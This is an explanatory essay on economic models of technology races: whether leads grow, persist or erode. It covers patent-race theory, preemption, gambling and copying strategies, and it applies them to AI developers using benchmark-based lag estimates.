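# Whether leads in technology races grow or erode

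## What counts as a lead, and what can happen to it?

A technology race is a competition in which several parties work towards the same capability and gain by having it first or by having more of it than the others. Two drug companies seeking the same patent are in a race, as the United States and the Soviet Union were several times during the Cold War. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot and DeepSeek in China, are in one now. Economists have modelled these contests since about 1980, mostly with patents in mind, and have repeatedly asked whether the party in front tends to stay there. Their answers conflict, partly because their models differ in what the parties are racing for and in what it means to be ahead.

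Nobody can be ahead unless progress accumulates. In several early models of patent competition, a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of making the discovery, just as someone who has bought a lottery ticket every week for ten years is no closer to the jackpot than someone buying her first. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues declined to call such a contest a race, because no firm in it can pull ahead.

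### What the parties can win

In a winner-take-all race, the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize. A patent is the standard example, though a simplified one, since rivals can often imitate a patented product. An election fits the definition better. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, a draft he later abandoned, treats a campaign as a contest in which nobody wins anything until polling day, when whoever is in front takes the prize and the margin of defeat makes no difference to the loser.

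In other races, each party receives a continuing flow of profit or influence that depends on the current gap, and there may be no finish line. Two firms with competing products, for example, divide the market each year according to whose product is better. Rasmusen's example among states is an arms race, where the stronger side has influence for as long as it stays stronger, because it could win a war that may never come. If the flow varies smoothly with the gap, being slightly behind reduces a party's profit or influence only slightly.

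With a threshold prize, a capability above some level, or a gap above some size, gives its holder power over the other parties, perhaps including the power to stop them from racing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the threshold with nuclear weapons. When the United States had the bomb, its enemies had only conventional explosives, because there is no slightly worse nuclear bomb that destroys half a city. By contrast, when it had stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were somewhat easier to detect. Alexander compares AI to stealth bombers, except in the scenario where a system improves itself past some critical point almost overnight.

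His sorting is a little too neat. A gradual technology can also give one side power over a rival once the gap is wide enough. Slightly better planes give an air force an edge, but if the other side can neither see nor reach them, that air force may control the sky. Most real races also offer rewards both along the way and at the end. A war brings little benefit while it lasts and a great deal at the end (another of Rasmusen's cases), and an AI company can earn revenue from today's models while hoping for, or fearing, a later threshold.

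### Time lead and capability gap

A lead can be measured in time or in capability. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is the difference, or the ratio, between their capabilities at one moment. These measures are not interchangeable, though people treat them as if they were.

Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, exactly four months behind. If capability grows linearly, by 10 units a month, the leader is always 40 units ahead, but the ratio of its capability to the follower's falls towards one. If capability instead doubles every four months, the leader always has twice the follower's capability, and the absolute gap also doubles every four months. In the table, both leaders start from 100 at month 0.

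| Month | Linear: leader / follower | Gap | Ratio | Doubling: leader / follower | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 140 / 100 | 40 | 1.40 | 200 / 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 16 | 260 / 220 | 40 | 1.18 | 1,600 / 800 | 800 | 2 |
| 28 | 380 / 340 | 40 | 1.12 | 12,800 / 6,400 | 6,400 | 2 |

The time lead is four months in every row. With steady doubling, the ratio equals 2 raised to the power of (time lead ÷ doubling time). If the doubling time falls to two months, the same four-month lead eventually gives a ratio of 2², or four. The leader reaches the faster stretch of the path first, and the ratio climbs from two to four over the four months before the follower reaches it too.

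The same rule shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the follower cuts its lag from four months to three while the doubling time falls from four months to two. The ratio rises from 2 to about 2.8, so the follower is further behind in capability even though it is a month closer in time. Whether automated research could speed AI up in this way is a separate question, but the pace of progress does change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best score to April 2024, after which the same lead in months was worth nearly twice as many points.

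Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the measure. The ECI frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so a four-month lead is a little under five points. Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time horizon for software work doubles about every four months, so the same four-month lead is about a factor of two.

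Measuring leads in time is useful mainly because it allows comparisons across technologies that share no unit. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years before a given date the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country did on that date. Uruguay's electricity production per head in 1990 matched the American figure for 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

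Comin and colleagues' income figures also contain a real case in which the two measures give different results. Between 1950 and 2000, the countries that started the most years behind the United States tended to shorten their lag the most, although the starting lag explained only 12 per cent of the variation. South Korea went from 183 years behind to 34, while Argentina slipped from 16 to 59. Yet the usual studies of income levels find no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. Both findings can be true because Comin and colleagues compare a country's growth with American growth when the United States was at the same stage of development. A country that merely matches today's American growth rate keeps the ratio of its income to American income constant, but it still shortens its lag in years if the United States took longer to achieve the same rise in income.

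Where growth is slow, a small gap in level can mean a lag of many years. Women's life expectancy in the European Union is less than 7 per cent higher than men's, but *S-Time-Distance* (2018) reports that men reach a given life expectancy 26 years after women did.

Comin and colleagues measure backwards, to when the leader was where the follower is now, whereas the time lead defined above runs forwards, to when the follower will reach the leader's current position. The two are equal if the follower retraces the leader's path at the same pace. Otherwise they differ, and the forward figure is a forecast until the follower catches up. Looking back, scaling01 put Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, some 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Looking forward, the same author expected Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6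 and 8.8 months after its April release. These estimates rely on a preliminary score for Kimi K3 and a converted one for Mythos Preview, so the difference between the backward and forward figures is more reliable than their exact values. Even after the follower catches up, it can be unclear which date the gap describes. *How far behind are open models?* raises this question about DeepSeek's R1, which crossed a benchmark threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Those 4.3 months were the forward-looking lead in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and the backward-looking lag when R1 came out.

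Converting between months and points is also rougher in practice than in the table. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and by 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The mismatch probably arises in part because scores rise in jumps as new models are released. A follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's releases, so anyone measuring the lag must choose one of the two or fit a smooth line through all the leader's releases. For Kimi K3, that choice moved scaling01's backward figure from as little as 4.4 months to 6.1. The lag also depends on the capability measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

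The right measure of a lead depends on the prize. If the first to finish takes everything, time to the finish matters, and a quality gap along the way brings no reward. If profit comes from having a better product today, the capability gap matters, because customers compare current products. If the prize comes from crossing a threshold, both matter, because the gap determines whether the leader can impose its will and the time lead determines how long it has to do so before others reach the threshold too.

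### Four patterns, and whether a lead has to grow

A lead can widen, hold, shrink or change hands. In increasing dominance, a term from the economist John Vickers, the leader tends to outwork the follower, so the gap tends to widen. Rasmusen contrasts this with Vickers's other term, action-reaction, in which the follower tends to outwork the leader and the lead tends to alternate. Persistence means that the gap stays about the same. Catch-up means that the gap shrinks, whether or not the follower ever overtakes the leader. Leapfrogging means that a follower passes the leader instead of only drawing level, and action-reaction is one way to get a series of leapfrogs.

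Vickers's terms describe both effort and outcome, which can differ. A leader can work harder than everyone else and still lose ground if its discoveries leak to rivals. The label also depends on the measure. In the right half of the table, the lead over the follower is persistent when measured in months or as a ratio, but it is a runaway lead in absolute terms.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish "leapfrogging", which means moving ahead of a rival in knowledge, from winning the race. In their first model, a firm's chance of discovery depends on its accumulated experience. A late starter can never accumulate more experience than an early one that keeps working, but it can still get lucky and make the discovery first, winning without ever having led.

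It is tempting to assume that a lead settles a race by growing. It need not. In that same model, the early starter's advantage in experience stays exactly the same size for as long as both firms work, and under certain conditions the follower nevertheless gives up at the outset, however small the advantage. Economists call this preemption: the follower quits because it sees that the leader will stay ahead. Growth without decision is just as possible. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, as Alexander points out, but the balance of power between countries did not shift, and every developed country now has electricity. A lead can even decide something while it is eroding. America's rivals soon built nuclear weapons of their own, and Alexander credits the brief monopoly with winning the Second World War. (That is generous, since Germany had surrendered before the first nuclear test, but the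 point stands for Japan.)

### Chance, past spending and empty threats

To work out when a follower will quit, economists describe uncertain progress with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of making a discovery, given that it has not yet been made. A firm with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year waits five years on average. If a rival has a rate of 0.3, the rates add up to 0.5, so the first discovery by either firm takes two years on average, and the slower firm gets there first two times in five. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the hazard rate rises with experience, so the early starter has the better chance at every moment but is never sure of winning.

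A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. A sensible firm ignores it and compares what it still has to spend with what it can still win. Suppose a patent is worth 50 million and takes 110 million to reach. A firm that has spent nothing should stay out, but one that has already spent 80 million should carry on, because it can get the patent for another 30 million, even though the project as a whole was a mistake. The past spending matters only because it has reduced what the firm still has to spend, which makes the firm hard to drive out of the race.

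The last idea is that an equilibrium can depend on a threat that a firm would not carry out. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of plans such that no party gains by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. Fudenberg and colleagues consider two firms in a race that would be profitable for one of them alone but a loss for both together. Suppose the firm that is behind vows to continue no matter what. If the leader believes the vow, its best reply is to quit. These two plans form an equilibrium, but the vow is not credible, because if the leader stayed, the follower would do better to drop out.

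Subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, removes such cases. It requires each party's plan to be its best course from every situation that could arise, including those its threats are meant to prevent. In a race with a definite end, one finds such plans by working out what each party would do at the last decision, then at the one before it, and so on back to the start. Without this requirement, as Fudenberg and colleagues remark, preemption is so easy that followers can preempt leaders. The requirement suits parties that are free to change course at any time. If a company has signed contracts it cannot escape, or a government would fall if it backed down, quitting has worse consequences, and the threat to continue may no longer be empty.

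## When does a small head start settle a race?

Fudenberg and colleagues use the term "ε-preemption" for races in which even the smallest head start makes the follower quit, since ε (epsilon) is the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. Such preemption happens only if the prize is the right size.

### A head start in experience

Two firms compete for a patent worth V. Each pays c a year while it does research, and its hazard rate μ depends only on its experience, the time it has spent on the project. A firm cannot speed up its research, and if it stops it cannot return. Its expected profit per year is μV − c, which is negative at first, when the firm knows little, and later turns positive. Early research is therefore an investment in a better chance of discovery later.

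Fudenberg and colleagues assume three things:

1. A firm with the race to itself would expect a profit.
2. If two firms both stayed until one made the discovery, each would expect a loss.
3. One firm starts before the other.

Under certain conditions, a race provably has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In it, the early starter works until it makes the discovery, and the late starter drops out immediately, however short the head start.

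In an invented example, the patent is worth 100, research costs 10 a year, and a firm's hazard rate starts at zero and rises by about 0.025 with each year of experience. Ignoring interest, a firm on its own needs eight years on average to succeed, so it expects to spend 80 and make a profit of 20. If two firms start level and both stay in the race, one of them succeeds after 5.7 years on average. Each expects to spend 57 for an even chance of winning 100, and so expects to lose about 7.

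A firm that starts a month behind its rival would still win 49 times in 100 if both stayed to the end. It quits anyway because of what would happen some months later.

A firm's prospects improve as it works, because its hazard rate rises and its past spending is sunk. After about eight and a half months of research, the leader expects to at least break even by continuing, even if the follower never gives up. From then on, the leader will not leave. The follower reaches its own break-even point about six weeks later. If both are still in the race when the leader reaches this point, the follower quits, because the leader is certain to stay and the follower would expect a loss if it stayed too.

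The leader never quits. Suppose instead that it might, and take the last date on which it would consider quitting. The follower knows that the leader will never quit after that date, so the follower will quit by that date. The leader would then be foolish to quit just beforehand, when it is about to gain a profitable monopoly, so there can be no such date.

The follower's remaining options are to leave now or to pay for some months of research first. It leaves now, because its chance of a discovery in those months is worth less than 2 a year and the research costs 10.

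The follower quits because the leader always stays ahead, so the follower still faces a loss whenever the leader is just breaking even. This has little to do with the follower's odds of winning. The argument fails if the follower can become the favourite, as in a two-stage race where the firm that is behind can still finish the first stage before its rival.

### A race in steps, observed with a delay

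The result might depend on the assumption that firms cannot work harder, so Fudenberg and colleagues also study a race in which firms choose their speed but learn of each other's progress only after a delay.

The invention now requires a fixed number of steps, and luck plays no part in completing them. In each period, a firm can take zero, one or two steps. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5, and two steps in the same period cost 12, so hurrying raises the cost per step. The firms choose at the same time and see each other's choices only after the period ends. The first to complete the required steps wins the patent. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm with more total steps, and a coin toss breaks a tie.

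Such a race is solved by working backward from the end. Suppose each firm has one step left. If both took a single step, each would expect 50 − 5 = 45. But a firm that took two steps against a rival's one would win outright and net 88. Both therefore take two steps and tie, and each expects 50 − 12 = 38.

Suppose instead that the leader has one step left and the follower two. The leader can guarantee itself 88 by taking two steps, or get 95 by taking one if the follower quits. A follower certain that the leader would take one step would take two and force a tie, but it would quit if it were certain the leader would take two, and the leader would then do better to take one. Both therefore have to be unpredictable. The leader takes one step with probability 0.24, which makes taking two steps worth 0.24 × 50 − 12 = 0 to the follower. The follower quits with probability 0.86, which makes taking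 one step worth 0.86 × 95 + 0.14 × 45 = 88 to the leader, the same as taking two. The leader's position is therefore worth 88 and the follower's is worth nothing.

When the leader has two steps left and the follower has three, a successful dash only brings the follower level at one step each, a position worth 38. The leader can therefore take the slow pace a little more often, with probability 12/38, or about 0.32. The follower quits with probability 55/57, or about 0.96, and draws level in only about one in 90 such races.

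A follower two steps behind always quits. Even if it spent 12 to take two steps while the leader took one, it would start the next period one step behind, and that position is also worth nothing.

| Steps left (leader / follower) | Leader | Follower | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 (level) | Two steps | Two steps | 38 | 38 |
| 1 / 2 | One step with probability 0.24, otherwise two | Quits with probability 0.86, otherwise two steps | 88 | 0 |
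| 2 / 2 (level) | Two steps | Two steps | 38 | 38 |
| 2 / 3 | One step with probability 0.32, otherwise two | Quits with probability 0.96, otherwise two steps | 88 | 0 |
| 2 / 4 | One step | Quits | 90 | 0 |

A small lead is even more decisive further from the finish. Being level is worth less there because the firms still have an expensive sprint ahead of them. It is worth 26 to each firm with three or four steps left, 14 with five or six, and only 2 with seven or eight. Drawing level costs 12, so a follower one step behind is certain to quit if the leader has eight or more steps to go. When level firms each have nine or more steps left, they choose their speeds at random and make nothing on average. Once one of them gets ahead, the other quits and the survivor slows down.

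The follower has a chance only because the leader observes its progress with a delay. Suppose that firms can observe each other twice as often. In each half-period, a firm can take half a step for 2.5 or a whole step for 6. If the follower hurries while the leader does not, it now gains only half a step before the leader sees this and responds, so it competes only when it is at most half a step behind. Halving the delay again also halves the largest lead the follower can contest. In the limit, firms compete only when they are exactly level, so ε-preemption returns even when firms can choose their effort.

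One step is the distance the leader covers in one period at its ordinary pace. A follower therefore stays in contention only if its lag, measured in time at that pace, is no longer than the time it can hide its work. If rivals can hide half a year's progress, a three-month lead may not settle the race. Fudenberg and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the follower's expected profit of exactly zero, since it could be positive with enough luck in discovery and a long enough delay.

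### How a large prize keeps the follower in

The experience model produces ε-preemption only for medium-sized prizes. In the invented example, nobody enters for a prize below 80, because even a lone firm would lose money. Between 80 and about 113, one firm can profit but two cannot, and any head start decides the race. Above about 113, two firms that start level can both expect to profit from staying to the end, so each does best to stay whatever the other does. Preemption is then impossible, as Fudenberg and colleagues note.

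A long head start can still drive the follower out. If the prize is 120, a follower one month behind expects a profit of about 3, and one a year behind roughly breaks even. A follower two years behind would lose about 2, so it quits. A day's lead could settle the race when the prize was smaller, but with this prize it takes a lead of well over a year.

This exception probably covers many of the races people care about most, since parties tend to race hardest when they believe the prize is enormous. But it depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of competing, and that cost may rise with the prize. The example fixes research spending at 10 a year. If firms can instead spend more to move faster, a larger prize may lead them to outspend each other until two of them can no longer both make money. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that ε-preemption then returns.

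The exception also requires that luck give the follower some chance of winning. The follower in the experience model had a 49% chance, but a follower two steps behind in the step-by-step race has none, so no prize is large enough to help it.

Doubling the prize to 200 has a mixed effect on a follower one step behind. The follower will sometimes fight when the leader has as many as fifteen steps left, up from seven. Fudenberg and colleagues say that a larger prize makes the follower try harder, but their formula gives the opposite result close to the finish. With two and three steps left, the follower's probability of quitting rises from 0.96 to 0.98, and the leader takes the slow pace less often.

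Luck in making progress, like luck in discovery, can stop a small head start from settling a race. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), only the firm in front can win at any given moment, but either firm can swap steady progress for a gamble that may move it forwards or backwards. The follower takes the gamble even when it yields less progress on average than steady work, because nothing else can put it in front. It quits only when the gap passes a threshold, which grows without limit as the prize rises or the cost of competing falls, and shrinks to zero as the gamble becomes less variable. Liu therefore recovers ε-preemption as the special case in which progress is predictable.

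### When the incumbent has more to lose

A firm that already dominates a market may be able to keep rivals out without any head start in research. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) found that under certain conditions a monopolist profits from preempting potential competitors, so the monopoly persists. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached a similar conclusion in 1982. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) explains their model as an auction in which the firm that spends the most on research is certain to get the patent.

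Suppose an incumbent monopolist earns 100 if it keeps its market to itself. If a newcomer wins the patent on a rival technology at auction, the two will compete, and the incumbent will earn 30 and the newcomer 40. The newcomer will bid at most 40. The incumbent will bid up to 70, the amount it would lose if the newcomer got the patent. The incumbent wins whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together, which is normal because competition pushes prices down. It may want the patent only to keep competitors from getting it. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) describe the result as shelving, in which the monopolist holds patents that it neither uses nor licenses.

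A head start is a different advantage from valuing the patent more. In the experience model, both firms value the patent equally, and one loses because it started later. In the auction, neither firm is ahead, and the incumbent wins because the patent is worth more to it. The two advantages can belong to different firms. Gilbert notes that in a 1985 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, a firm with less accumulated research can be the effective leader if it values the prize more, has lower costs or is more patient.

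The auction result is fragile, and economists soon challenged it. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made discovery uncertain instead of assuming a certain winner, and found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and gets the patent less than half the time. The incumbent has less to gain from faster research because a new product would replace its existing profits sooner, while a newcomer has no such profits to lose. Gilbert accepts this argument for inventions so good that the old technology no longer limits what their owner can charge. For more modest inventions, he says it is easy to construct plausible cases in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

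Resale is another problem because it removes the incumbent's advantage, as Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If the newcomer wins in the example, the two firms earn 70 together, but they could earn 100 if the newcomer sold the patent to the incumbent. If they split the extra 30 evenly, winning the patent is worth 55 to the newcomer. The incumbent gets 45 instead of 30 when it loses, so its top bid falls to 55, the same as the newcomer's. The top bids are also equal for any other split.

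The auction result also requires the incumbent to be a monopolist. Gilbert reports that Vickers showed that where many firms already compete, a newcomer may outbid all of them for a small improvement. The auction therefore supports the claim that leaders stay ahead only when a monopolist can secure the sole route into its market by spending more, and its rival cannot sell it that route afterwards.

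### Rewards for the runner-up

All these races end with a patent, and the loser gets nothing for its work. But if a trailing firm earns money from its current technology during the race, it can profit from staying in even if it never catches up.

Fudenberg returned to the subject with Andrew Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), this time with AI companies in mind. In their model, each of two firms earns a continuing profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Racing ahead of safety research exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. In one type of equilibrium, both race at full speed forever. In another, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of what is safe, but a firm that is behind always races to catch up. Falling behind doesn't make a firm quit in either type, because each advance raises its profit by the same percentage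 however large the gap.

That result depends partly on assuming that development costs nothing. If each advance cost enough, a distant follower with little profit to increase might well give up. Still, continuing revenue may help explain why developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai have stayed in the AI race despite being several months behind.

In the step-by-step race, delay lets a follower gain on the leader unnoticed. But when Fudenberg and Koh let firms in their model hide their newest capabilities until deployment, a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that has agreed to hold back can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

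Certainty that a rival will never quit makes the follower in the experience model quit, but it can also keep a firm in the race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can permanently stop developing and keep the profits from what they have already built, while further development by either firm risks a disaster for both. When the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. But a firm that is convinced enough that its rival will never stop keeps going, because stopping alone would cost it profits without removing the danger.

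## When can a follower overtake the leader?

In the experience model, the follower gives up because it can never become the favourite. A follower that has some way of getting ahead may have good reason to continue. It might make an intermediate discovery first, catch up in secret, gamble on an unlikely project, or switch to a new technology in which the leader's experience counts for little. The leader can respond to each of these moves, though not always successfully.

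### Luck at an intermediate discovery

Fudenberg and colleagues also study a two-stage race. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start work on a patentable design, and everyone learns immediately when a firm finishes the first stage.

Suppose each firm has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year in both stages, so a stage takes two years on average. The patent is worth 100, research costs 15 a year in stage one and 20 a year in stage two, and firms discount future money at 5 per cent a year. In stage two, a firm's expected profit is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 a year until someone wins. If it is alone there, its position is worth 30 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 54.5. If its rival is there too, the race ends twice as fast, and each position is worth 30 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 28.6.

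If a firm is still in stage one when its rival reaches stage two, continuing would mean paying 15 a year for a 0.5 hazard rate of reaching a position worth 28.6, an expected gain of only 14.3 a year. It would lose about 0.7 overall, so it quits. The first firm to finish stage one therefore has stage two to itself, which is worth 54.5. That prize leads both firms to race in stage one, where each expects to make (0.5 × 54.5 − 15) ÷ 1.05, or about 11.7.

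With these numbers, each firm would expect a profit of about 5.5 even if neither ever quit. Fudenberg and colleagues are interested in harsher races, where both firms would expect to lose money if neither quit. Raising the cost of stage one to 20 a year creates such a race, with an expected loss of about 1.6 each. In the experience model, that expected loss would make any late starter quit at once. Here both firms still enter, each expecting a profit of about 6.9, because whichever loses stage one will quit rather than keep spending.

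In this example, neither firm is ahead until one finishes stage one. If the hazard rate in stage one instead rises with experience, an early starter is the favourite, but a late starter can still finish the stage first and force the early starter out. Once the early starter has enough experience, however, it is so likely to finish stage one soon that it carries on even after being overtaken. With the original costs, it reaches that point by the time its hazard rate is 0.525. A follower that finishes stage one late therefore gains less than one that finishes early, because it still has a rival in stage two.

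The leader's main defence is to spend more. If firms can progress faster by spending more, and only one can survive in stage two, they will compete for the preliminary invention as they would for a patent, and that spending contest can restore ε-preemption.

### Hidden progress

The loser of stage one quits because it knows it has lost, but firms often do their research in secret. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies a race in which a patent again takes two breakthroughs but firms can't see whether a rival has made the first. Firms can choose any hazard rate (the chance of a breakthrough per unit of time), at a cost that rises with its square, so a discouraged firm slows down instead of quitting.

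If progress were public, a rival's breakthrough would discourage a firm that had none and spur on a firm that had one. When progress is hidden, each firm has to guess, and over time it grows more convinced that its rival has made the breakthrough. It never becomes certain, because a rival that made the breakthrough long ago would probably have the patent by now. A firm without a breakthrough therefore gradually reduces its effort. If it makes one, its effort jumps and then keeps rising.

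A follower gains most from secrecy when its own progress is hidden but the leader's is public. If the follower makes the breakthrough unnoticed, it knows that it has caught up, but the leader doesn't. The follower then works harder than the leader and is more likely to win the patent. The leader can respond only to the possibility that the follower has caught up, and in Kocourek's model it works steadily harder the longer the follower has had to do so.

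Kocourek also asks whether a firm should announce its breakthrough, assuming it can prove the claim without giving away the technology, as Samsung did with a video of its folding phone. The announcement discourages a rival that has no breakthrough. But it encourages a rival that has one or makes one later, and that rival will never announce its own in return. Which effect is stronger depends on how difficult the research is, which Kocourek measures as the discount rate times the cost of effort, divided by the value of the patent. In his numerical results, a firm announces at once when this figure is above about 0.17, because the rival probably still has a long way to go. Below about 0.11 it stays silent, since the rival would soon catch up anyway. In between, it would like the rival to announce first, so it waits or leaves the decision to chance.

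Secrecy can also give a follower more time. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, consider firms that already have something to patent and are improving it in private. If the firms could see each other's progress, they would file early, for small improvements, for fear of being beaten to the patent office. Secrecy weakens that fear, so both wait longer. The firm with the better invention may still be waiting when the other has a lucky advance and files first. Stronger patents can make this more likely, because when research is costly compared with developing the results, they raise the value of waiting for a better invention more than the value of filing now.

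The leader can respond by filing sooner and accepting a patent on a lesser invention. *The patenting versus publishing dilemma* explains that an application stays secret for 18 months, so filing does not immediately reveal the leader's position.

The leader can also use defensive publication, which means publishing a result to prevent others from patenting it or something close to it. This can work because an invention has to be new to qualify for a patent. Kocourek cites Lichtman and colleagues (2000) and Baker and Mezzetti (2005), who study the practice as a way to prevent or delay a rival's patent. But a firm that publishes before it files may spoil its own application. According to *Guidance for reconciling patent rights and disclosure of findings at scientific meetings*, disclosure after filing does not harm the application and may still block later ones in the field.

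A follower can also use defensive publication. If the leader is about to file for a patent, the follower can publish its own results so that the leader's invention no longer looks new enough to patent, and the race continues. Defensive publication teaches rivals something, whichever side uses it, and it protects only against a rival's patent. Where the prize is the capability itself, as in an arms race, publishing would help the follower.

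### Gambling from behind

A follower can also make its own luck by gambling, as in Liu's model, partly because it often has little left to lose.

Suppose two firms divide profits of 100 a year according to who has the better product:

| Steps ahead of the rival | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 95 |

A firm that is behind can have reason to take risks that the leader avoids. Suppose a safe project leaves the gap unchanged, while a risky one moves the firm one step forward or one step back with equal chances. A firm two steps behind might earn 10 by playing safe and 15 on average by gambling, while a firm two steps ahead might earn 90 by playing safe and 85 on average by gambling. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which this pattern holds in an endless race.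 In an earlier model, *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is also more likely to take the riskier path.

There is some evidence from sport that competitors sometimes take more risks when they are behind. *Risk-taking, loss aversion, and performance feedback in dynamic and heterogeneous tournaments* reviews studies in which losing basketball teams try more three-point shots, and weightlifters who are ranked low or just behind the leader attempt heavier weights. But a research laboratory, unlike an athlete, may not know where it stands or when the contest will end.

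The pattern can fail when the firms are close together, because both may gamble. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, give a condition under which this happens, and one of the firms then soon becomes dominant. Liu finds that a leader will sometimes gamble even with a large lead. If the risky project is better on average than steady work, but not by enough to justify the risk on that basis alone, the leader plays safe while the follower is close and gambles when the follower is about to give up. It gambles then because a success would drive the follower out and a failure would still leave the leader well ahead.

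A threshold prize can reverse the pattern. Suppose a firm earns 55 when it is one step ahead, 60 when it is two ahead and all 100 when it is three ahead, because it can then shut its rival out. A leader two steps ahead now gains by gambling, which raises its average earnings from 60 to 77.5. The follower would rather play safe and earn 40, since gambling would earn it only 22.5 on average.

### Copying the follower

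A leader can take much of the risk out of the race by doing whatever the follower does. In a two-boat sailing race, the leading boat matches the other's moves so that a lucky wind helps both. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) applies this idea to two firms with fixed research budgets, each choosing between two research paths. If they choose the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, but on different paths one can succeed while the other fails. The leader therefore wants to be on the same path as the follower, who wants to be on a different one.

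In this example, profits are those in the table above, the leader is two steps ahead, and each firm cares only about the next round. One path succeeds half the time and the other 45 per cent of the time. If either firm were predictable, the other would take advantage of it, so both must choose at random. The leader takes the better path with probability 0.6 and the follower with probability 0.4. The follower catches up a step more often than if it always followed the leader, but it succeeds slightly less often than the leader. On average, the gap widens by a hundredth of a step per round.

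That effect is tiny, but it grows if the second path is worse. If the second path succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, the follower still takes it nine times in ten, and the gap widens by 0.16 steps per round. Below 25 per cent, the second path fails too often to be worth taking, so both firms take the better path and the gap stops changing. Choosing a different path therefore gives the follower its chance to overtake, though it will usually fall further behind.

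Cabral proves the general result only when the two paths are nearly equally good and either the leader is far ahead or the firms are very patient or very impatient. He also assumes that the firms choose at the same time. He suspects that the leader would gain a further advantage if it saw the follower's choice first, and that the follower would recover some ground if it saw the leader's. If so, a follower has good reason to hide its path as well as its progress. Several followers on different paths would also be harder to cover, since a leader with a fixed budget can't copy them all.

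### When success makes the leader slow to change

A leader that already makes good profits from an old technology may be less eager than a newcomer to replace it. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and Gilbert reviews it.

Suppose a monopolist makes a product for 60 a unit. At a price of P it can sell 100 − P units, so its best price is 80, at which it sells 20 units and makes a profit of 400. A new process would cut the unit cost to 40 in one case and to 10 in another. Whoever invents it gets a permanent patent.

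| | Cost falls to 40 | Cost falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's profit with the new process | 900 | 2,025 |
| Newcomer's profit with the new process | 800 | 2,025 |
| Monopolist's gain if nobody else would invent it | 500 | 1,625 |
| Monopolist's gain if a newcomer would otherwise get it | 900 | 2,025 |

If the newcomer's unit cost is 40, it has to charge just under 60 to keep the old process out of the market, so it makes a profit of 800, where a monopolist would make 900. If its unit cost is 10, its most profitable price is 55, which firms using the old process cannot match. Arrow called an invention of this second kind drastic.

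Arrow compared the second and third rows. Both inventions are worth more to the newcomer, because the monopolist has to subtract the 400 it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. This comparison assumes that the monopolist keeps its old profit if it does nothing. The fourth row drops that assumption, and the monopolist will now outbid the newcomer for the smaller invention, as in Gilbert and Newbery's auction. For the drastic invention, the two values are equal, so the monopolist has no advantage.

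The replacement effect returns when discovery is uncertain, which is why the challenger invests more than the monopolist in Reinganum's model. A monopolist that loses the race can still try to buy the patent, but this helps only if the invention is not drastic. With a drastic invention, the newcomer already earns as much as a monopolist could, so neither side would gain from a sale.

The argument is also weaker for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. Gilbert points out that a monopolist can sell the old and new products to different customers, and may earn more from both than a newcomer could from the new one alone. Competing firms whose products differ also have some existing profits to lose. He therefore finds no general rule that monopolists have less reason to invent new products.

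### Leapfrogging between countries

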